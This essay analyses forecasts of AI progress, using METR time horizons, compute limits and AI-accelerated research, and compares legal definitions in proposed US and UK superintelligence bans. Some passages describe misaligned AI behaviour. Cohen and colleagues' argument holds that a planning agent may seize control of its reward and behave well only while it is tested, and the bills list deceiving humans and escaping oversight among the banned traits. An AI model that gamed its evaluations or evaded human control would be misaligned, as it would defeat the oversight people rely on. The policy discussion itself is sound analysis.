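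METR collects software and research tasks that take people anywhere from a second to 16 hours, and times experts doing many of them. It runs each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

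Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how much the choice of success rate matters. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These give a *k* of about 0.58. On the same curve, the horizon would be about two minutes at 95% success and seven seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is not reliable, since a few faulty tests are enough to make a good model look worse than it is, but a system that works half the time is still very different from one that a company can leave unsupervised.

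| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The first four rows come from the table METR (2026) published in January. Opus 4.5 does better here than in the earlier test because METR used a larger set of tasks. METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours.

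In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates put the doubling time at around four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the update puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, with a doubling every 3.6 months.

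METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the January tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and the best models were running out of tasks they couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. David Rein of METR told people excited by the result that "extremely noisy" was meant seriously. The November update helps by adding much longer tasks, but METR again had to estimate how long people would need for them.

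### Extrapolating to a year of work

A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year. To get from 16 hours to 2,000, the horizon has to double

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 times.

Seven doublings from March 2026 would end in July 2028 if each takes four months, and in April 2030 if each takes seven. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, gives July 2028 and December 2029 at the same two rates. The two starting points give similar dates, but both depend on very long tasks that METR finds hard to measure. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, and an error that large would move the date by 15 months at the faster rate and 26 months at the slower one.

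A steady doubling time is also an assumption. If the doubling time starts at four months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling, the horizon reaches one work-year in December 2027 and becomes infinite by July 2029. The argument for an infinite horizon is that someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year project, so a system might at some point stop being limited by the length of a task. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used an accelerating curve like this one. So far, such a curve fits the data no better than a single change in the doubling time in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length.

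Correctly predicting when AI will complete tasks that take a person a year would not establish when superintelligence will arrive. A horizon measures how long a task takes a skilled person, and a system could finish a year's worth of ordinary programming without doing anything the best programmers couldn't. Superintelligence would have to outperform even the best programmers, as well as the best people in other fields.

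### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than the work in most jobs. A computer can score them, they do not involve other people or other AI agents, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and the model seldom has to ration a scarce resource. Witkin makes these points in *Against the METR graph*, though METR had already listed most of them, and adds that the people METR timed were few and unrepresentative. He concludes that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects mainly to the 50% success threshold and the restriction to software tasks.

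This restriction matters because time horizons vary by type of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other kinds of task and found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were tens of times shorter than for programming, although they were also growing quickly. In November 2026 METR also tested tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but nobody can quickly mark the choice of a research direction.

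Better evidence comes from companies that record how their own agents perform at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

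In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such records to make the most detailed case against the extrapolations. He calculates that at 80% success, the horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Different human baselines explain perhaps a third of the gap, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

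OpenAI's percentages suggest a reason. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range of task lengths gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. With two points per month the fit is uncertain, but it is plausible that the agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks and only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. People who extrapolate the first ability get early dates, and those who require the second get much later ones. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also relays from OpenAI the possibility that its researchers gave their agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

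| Starting point | 2,000 hours if doubling takes 4 months | If it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 4 hours at 80% success, March 2026 | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success on real work, October 2026 | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 |

The second row uses Naam's reading of METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview. Moving from test tasks to real work at the same reliability delays the estimated arrival by roughly two to three years, if the real-work horizon grows as fast as the benchmark one. If Naam is right that it grows far more slowly, the estimate in the last row is much too early.

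### What could slow the growth of computing power

Part of the trend comes from using more computation to train each new model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. If growth continued at that rate from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, the largest training run in 2030 would use between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI thought that about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by then, slightly below that range, and that electricity and chip production would be the tightest limits.

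The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, by Epoch AI's ranking, drew about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site's power doubled every year, it would need about 15 gigawatts in 2030. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but they still need the electricity, and utilities often take years to build power lines and connect new plants. Memory is another limit. AI chips need fast, stacked memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which take years to build a new factory.

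Money may run short before either. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Four more years of that growth would bring the total above $7 trillion a year, about a fifth of US economic output. Investors would need to see enormous revenue first, and revenue has grown quickly so far. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

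The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027 for another reason. Much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers used very little of it at first, so they could increase it cheaply. A tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only 9% if reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the budget, but makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive if it takes up half. Ord also thinks each further increase adds relatively little ability. On this view, the fast doublings since 2024 were partly a one-off gain, and growth should fall back towards the older rate.

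His argument about costs is sound, but the prediction is still untested, and the slowdown might come too late to affect the nearer milestones. If the doubling time goes from four months to eight at the end of 2027, the 2,000-hour horizon arrives in early 2029 instead of mid-2028. The delay would be far longer for anything that needs ten or fifteen more doublings, which may well include superintelligence.

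### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A slowdown in computing power might not matter if AI systems do more and more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important evidence that they are starting to do so. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

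The main publishable evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which fits that guess.

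Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He agreed with many of the conclusions, but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

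The published part can be read in other ways. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord noted that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, Ord estimates progress at 1.4 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also gets 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, and between 1.1 and 2.9 with other methods. Anthropic might just have been catching up with its rivals. The acceleration at OpenAI looks small. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year on the index since August 2025, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI measured across the industry. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli reworked the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

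Staff surveys add very little to estimates of arrival. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true of the whole company, its models would be improving far more than twice as fast. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

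AI systems look less capable in experiments on actual research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to shorten the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster. People needed about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% improvement. The two best models achieved improvements of 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimated that AI was cheaper than human researchers only for budgets up to a limit of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although some ideas came from work with the company's coding agent.

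A speed-up from AI does not have to keep growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the process as a loop in which better AI produces more research and more research produces better AI. What counts is the product of the elasticities around the loop, meaning how many per cent of further improvement come back from an initial improvement of 1%. If the product is 0.5, the first 1% leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, and the total approaches 2%. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the loop, and stays that way. In general

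total improvement = initial improvement ÷ (1 − product),

as long as the product is below 1. At 1 or above, each round is at least as large as the last, and progress sustains its own acceleration.

On this simple reading, a doubling corresponds to a product of 0.5 and Ord's 1.4 to about 0.3, so neither is an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that the loops were not yet strong enough for one, but seemed to be getting stronger. They also warned that AI might become very good at raising benchmark scores without improving as much at broader paid work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number much like an epidemic's reproduction number and concludes that a company could pass the critical point before its progress visibly speeds up, which would be a problem for regulators. A company can also progress quickly without passing that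 point.

The loop could strengthen soon. METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it wasn't confident in the result. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning line at two years of progress in one year. In August the company said it had not reached that line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models already had, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the line. Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate its speed when selling shares, but this admission also commits it to expensive security measures.

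Developers might also slow down on purpose. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on 30 November Amodei called for a "speed limit" and postponed Anthropic's next large training run by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. With a doubling time of four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, so delays of this size hardly change the forecasts.

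### What forecasters expect

Small changes in a survey question can move forecasts by decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labour"), and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The questions differ mainly in what they bring to respondents' minds. Respondents to the labour question were first asked about particular jobs, and someone who pictures a surgeon or a nursery teacher may think of obstacles that the word "task" doesn't suggest.

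In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a narrower event, in which an AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The event counts as having happened only if most of the panel agrees that it has. The median expert gave an 80% chance of it happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

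In July 2026, forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, were much earlier. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires one system that passes a version of the Turing test, does well on a school exam and some language puzzles, and learns an old video game. The median forecast from about 1,800 people was August 2028. A stricter question, which adds two hours of hostile questioning and the assembly of a model car, had a median of October 2032. Neither set of tests is the same as AGI, and a system could pass both while failing at many jobs.

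The AI Futures Project has the earliest dates. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate later after *AI 2027* came out, but wrote in November that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The project thinks AI that can fully automate AI research will probably arrive in 2027, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance slightly below 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

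| Forecaster | Date asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
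| Metaculus, website users | July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, website users | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, its staff | November 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | 2027 |

The differences in wording, sample and date reinforce one another in this table. The late dates come from broad groups answering about whole occupations, and the early ones from enthusiasts and specialists answering about tests or AI research. The AI Futures forecast is also the only one made after METR's report on Anthropic, which changed several people's views. According to Rodriguez, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, said the report considerably raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years, and his colleague Buck Shlegeris now puts the chance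 of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Paul Christiano, who has joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown.

These people know the evidence well, but their agreement means less than it seems to because they belong to a small community, read each other's work, and all reacted to one heavily redacted document. Mother Jones notes that even most of that community expects such extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

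### Predictions that have already failed

Forecasts of fast progress have a long record of failure. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, Greenblatt (2025) admitted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but METR measured GPT-5's horizon that month at 2 hours 17 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* to imply a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025. The best models METR tested that year reached about half an hour.

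Sceptics were also wrong, often by more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put the chance at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%, but two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047.

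Even people who follow AI progress professionally have underestimated its pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February, and GPT-6 Astra was at about 40 by September. The curve in *AI 2027* was closer than it first appeared, because Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% success only a few months after the date on the chart. Greenblatt had tended to expect too much progress in 2025, then expected too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that he had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The record therefore supports a wider range than most forecasters give, rather than a correction of every forecast in the same direction.

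### Turning dates into a probability

A legislator needs to know the probability that AGI will arrive before a law can take effect, which a median arrival date doesn't provide. It is better to convert each forecast into a probability of arrival by that date, then average the probabilities, giving more weight to the forecasts one trusts more. If three forecasters give medians of 2028, 2032 and 2050, the average is about 2037, and a legislator who looked only at that average would miss a real chance of arrival before 2030.

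Where a forecaster gives only a median, a rough formula can fill in the rest:

probability within *t* years = *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *m*²),

where *m* is the number of years until the median. It reproduces Cotra's 2020 report fairly well. With a median 32 years away, the formula gives 11% by 2031 and 86% by 2100, where the report had 10% and almost 80%. It does worse for a large group whose members disagree. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027, and the formula gives only 3%.

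Three views, as of the end of 2026, differ on when AGI will arrive. In the fast view, the median arrival year is 2028, since anyone who expects superintelligence within two years must expect AGI at least as soon. The middle view uses a median of 2032, from the stricter Metaculus question. The slow view uses the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, with the probability of arrival by each date multiplied by the Institute's 80% chance that AGI arrives this century.

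| AGI by the end of | Fast view | Middle view | Slow view | Equal weights | Weights of 10%, 30% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 20% | 8% |
| 2030 | 80% | 31% | 2% | 38% | 19% |
| 2035 | 95% | 69% | 10% | 58% | 36% |
| 2040 | 98% | 84% | 20% | 68% | 47% |

The weights are a matter of judgement, but new evidence can change them. If OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work doubles every four months from its present 16 minutes, it will pass three hours by the end of 2027. If it is still below half an hour then, the fast view would deserve much less weight. The slow view would deserve much less weight if Anthropic's progress doubles in speed again.

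If a ban could not work until the end of 2030, the chance that somebody builds AGI first is 38% with equal weight on each view, and still about 19% with most of the weight on the slow view. Superintelligence would come later, by an unknown interval. If it takes two more years, it would arrive before the ban only if AGI is built by the end of 2028. The chance of that is 20% with equal weights and 8% with most of the weight on the slow view.

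## Defining the forbidden system by what it can do

Nobody can enforce a ban on superintelligence until the law defines which systems count. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The obvious approach is to define the forbidden system by what it can do, since its abilities make it dangerous. Legislators, campaigners and researchers have proposed at least six such definitions since 2024, and the same model could be legal under one and banned under another.

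The word "superintelligence" does not define which systems a ban would cover. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump ordered his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake.

### Definitions that compare AI with people

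The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets the highest bar, requiring a system to significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Equalling the best people at everything would not be enough. "Essentially all" allows a few exceptions, so a system that surpassed everyone in science, law and programming might still count even if it wrote weaker novels than the best novelists.

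US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had set a lower bar three weeks earlier. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), AI is superintelligent if it has three characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches towards broad objectives, it can "match or exceed" people across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. Because matching people is enough for the second characteristic, a human-level AI, or AGI, could count as superintelligence. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, partly to help Congress judge whether superintelligence was coming, but it would not ban such systems.

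Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed an actual ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released on 3 September 2026, uses almost the same wording as Hawley and Blumenthal but drops two of the three conditions. A system would only have to match or exceed people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Alternatively, a system would count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

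The sponsors used more than one threshold even on that day. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", which would leave out a system that only matches it. They had settled on the higher threshold by 23 September, when they introduced the bill. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describe the introduced text in similar terms.

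| Definition | Compared with people | Across | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Matches or exceeds | Most domains or tasks | Autonomy and possible self-modification are also necessary |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Significantly outperforms all | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks | Ability to disempower humanity is enough by itself |
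| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds | Most domains | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity is enough by itself |

Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" raised the main threshold from human level to just above it. The threshold is still far lower than the Statement's, because a system only has to beat people in most domains, and any margin is enough. The summary and the press release also don't specify which people. An average adult cannot draft a contract, translate Hungarian or prove a theorem, so AI that beats average adults in most domains may have existed for years, whereas AI that beats the best specialist in most domains would be well beyond AGI.

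The introduced bill also bans systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The libertarian magazine Reason also lists hacking and "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and reports that any one of the six traits is enough for a system to be banned. These traits probably matter more than the main definition, because a system is likely to acquire one of them long before it exceeds people in most domains.

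### Definitions by autonomy, planning or effect

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute warns against systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that waits for instructions is general and fairly intelligent but has little autonomy. Aguirre would reserve the heaviest restrictions for systems with all three properties, and would also limit computing power. This is how campaigners hope to ban superintelligence without losing medical AI. But such a ban could be hard to maintain because autonomy is easy to add. Developers turned chatbots into agents largely by giving them tools and letting them run repeatedly without a person in between, so a few days' work could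 turn a legal system into an illegal one.

Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a different line in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in Science in 2024. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", which choose plans by how well they are likely to serve a goal over a long period. An agent that maximises a reward has a reason to secure control over that reward and stop people from withholding it. Cohen and colleagues argue that testing can't rule this out. A capable agent that recognises the test can behave well until it is over, and a test that gives the agent a real chance to take control is itself dangerous. Their line has the advantage that developers know in advance whether they are building a planner, but they still need some measure of "sufficiently capable".

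ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026, contains no comparison with human ability. It defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel told Parliament that such a system would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

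This definition addresses the danger directly, regardless of what else the system can do. But it doesn't require the system to act on its own, so it could cover a program that can only hack and is directed by a foreign army. A system's legal status would also depend on its opponents. If the police improved their defences enough, a system would no longer count as superintelligent, even if nobody had changed it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate amendment on emergency shutdown powers, which is narrower because it requires autonomy. It covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

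The UK bill also sets a lower threshold. Ministers would have to list four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Each counts only if the system can do it with no more than nominal human involvement. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and an improvement is material if an expert would call it meaningful. A bank could therefore break the law by training a trading program to earn more money by itself.

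### Human level or above it

The best reason to draw the line at human level is that AI research is a cognitive task. By definition, an AGI could do most of it about as well as people can, and its developer could run thousands of copies. If the law banned only superintelligence, a company could legally build an AGI, the system most likely to produce superintelligence soon afterwards, and regulators might have only months to react.

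We can estimate how much warning they would need. Suppose the law forbids systems with a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and that regulators need 12 months to notice the danger, win in court and stop the work. They would have to start when the horizon reached

warning level = forbidden level ÷ 2^(reaction time ÷ doubling time).

The faster AI improves, the further the legal limit has to be below the level that is actually dangerous. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the warning level is about 610 hours. It falls to 250 hours if doubling takes four months, and to 31 hours if AI research speeds up until doubling takes two months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has reportedly passed 31 hours already, with a time horizon of about one human work week. The same reasoning applies to any ability that grows exponentially, although a time horizon is not a measure of superintelligence.

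A line drawn at human level is also easier to test, because examiners can give a model and a lawyer the same contract and compare the results. Testing above human level is harder. A game such as chess has a clear winner, but outside such games there may be nobody able to mark the answers.

The drawback of a lower line is that it forbids a larger number of useful systems. Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and a system that can do the work of a good medical researcher is close to what a human-level line forbids. Suppose that AGI would let doctors prevent half of all deaths and superintelligence would prevent the rest. By the earlier arithmetic, a ban on superintelligence alone is then worth a one-year delay if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.37 percentage points. A ban that also covers AGI would have to cut the risk by 0.73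 points. A ban on human-level AI would also take away products that companies may already be selling. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

Neither choice quite addresses the worry about AI research. A system could become an excellent AI researcher while remaining a poor lawyer, manager and doctor, so even a human-level threshold might be too high. This is presumably why both bills treat automated research separately. Doing so makes sense because it keeps a margin where supporters of a ban need it most, yet allows a human-level medical system that nobody uses to build other AI. In November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and suggested a "skinny bill"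 on that alone.

The two are hard to separate by ability, because the same programming skill is used to run a hospital's software and to run AI experiments. The UK bill therefore forbids an activity, which is AI research in which AI systems shape the objectives, designs or methods without a person approving each important stage in advance. Companies could still use AI assistants under supervision. But under the wording of ControlAI's draft, an employee who approved a hundred experiments a day without reading them might be enough to keep the operation legal. The draft's section on precursor skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but its section on automated research has no such phrase.

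### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

The published results for GPT-6 Astra are impressive but uneven. METR measured its time horizon at a work week, but in October, a month after its release, OpenAI's own agents completed only 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

| Definition | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Clear | People still do better at many research tasks |
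| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Undecidable | "Effectively" and "most domains" have no threshold |
| Sanders–Casar summary | Caught if "human" means a typical adult, otherwise undecidable | The summary names no human standard |
| Sanders–Casar bill, main definition | Undecidable | The sponsors have published no list of domains to count |
| Sanders–Casar bill, precursor traits | Probably caught | The sponsors say current models can hack and automate research |
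| UK bill, superintelligence | Undecidable | No published test pits a model against a state |
| UK bill, precursor skills | Next model probably caught | Training would have to avoid material gains in four skills |
| Aguirre's three properties | Undecidable | "High" has no cut-off |
| Cohen and colleagues' planning agents | Undecidable | It depends on how OpenAI trained the model and on "sufficiently capable" |

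The Statement's definition is the only one that the model clearly does not meet. The model failed two thirds of the research tasks that its developer's staff could finish in a day, and a system that outperformed everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks would not. This definition would also give the least warning, because a model could improve enormously and still not meet it.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows how a definition with several parts can make it impossible to decide whether a system qualifies. Astra can work autonomously for long stretches, but whether it does so "effectively", as the first condition requires, depends on whether finishing half of week-long tasks is good enough. The second condition, matching people across most domains, again depends on which people and which domains. The third is easier to meet than it looks, because the AI need only "potentially" be able to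 modify itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape control.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that OpenAI's models could get past a company's defences, but meeting the UK definition would mean defeating an army or an intelligence service, which is far harder. An ordinary benchmark couldn't establish whether a model can do that, so testers would have to simulate an attack on the British state in enough detail to make the result meaningful, and keep the model from noticing the simulation.

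The UK precursor skills matter for Astra's successor, because the offence lies mainly in improving a model. OpenAI would not commit an offence by training a better model if it took the precautions that ministers prescribed and the model gained no meaningful ability in hacking, manipulation, making money or dangerous technology. But it would be difficult to train a model that is much better at programming but no better at hacking.

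### Whether the American bill covers AI already in use

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November 2026 that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw the models that leading laboratories develop today. He relied partly on the sponsors' September press release, in which Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can already "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company, and its criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

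Schlangen also objects to the drafting. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Casar calls its target, only once and doesn't define it. It defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. He concedes that people could dispute whether the doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. He also complains that the bill punishes people for what a system could do, not for any harm it has done.

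Casar had answered the general charge before the article appeared, saying, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The bill does deliberately cover some present abilities. Casar wrote in the press release that it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including AI that develops new AI in place of people. According to the Sanders and Casar summary, a new federal department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a company might be able to repair a model and keep it.

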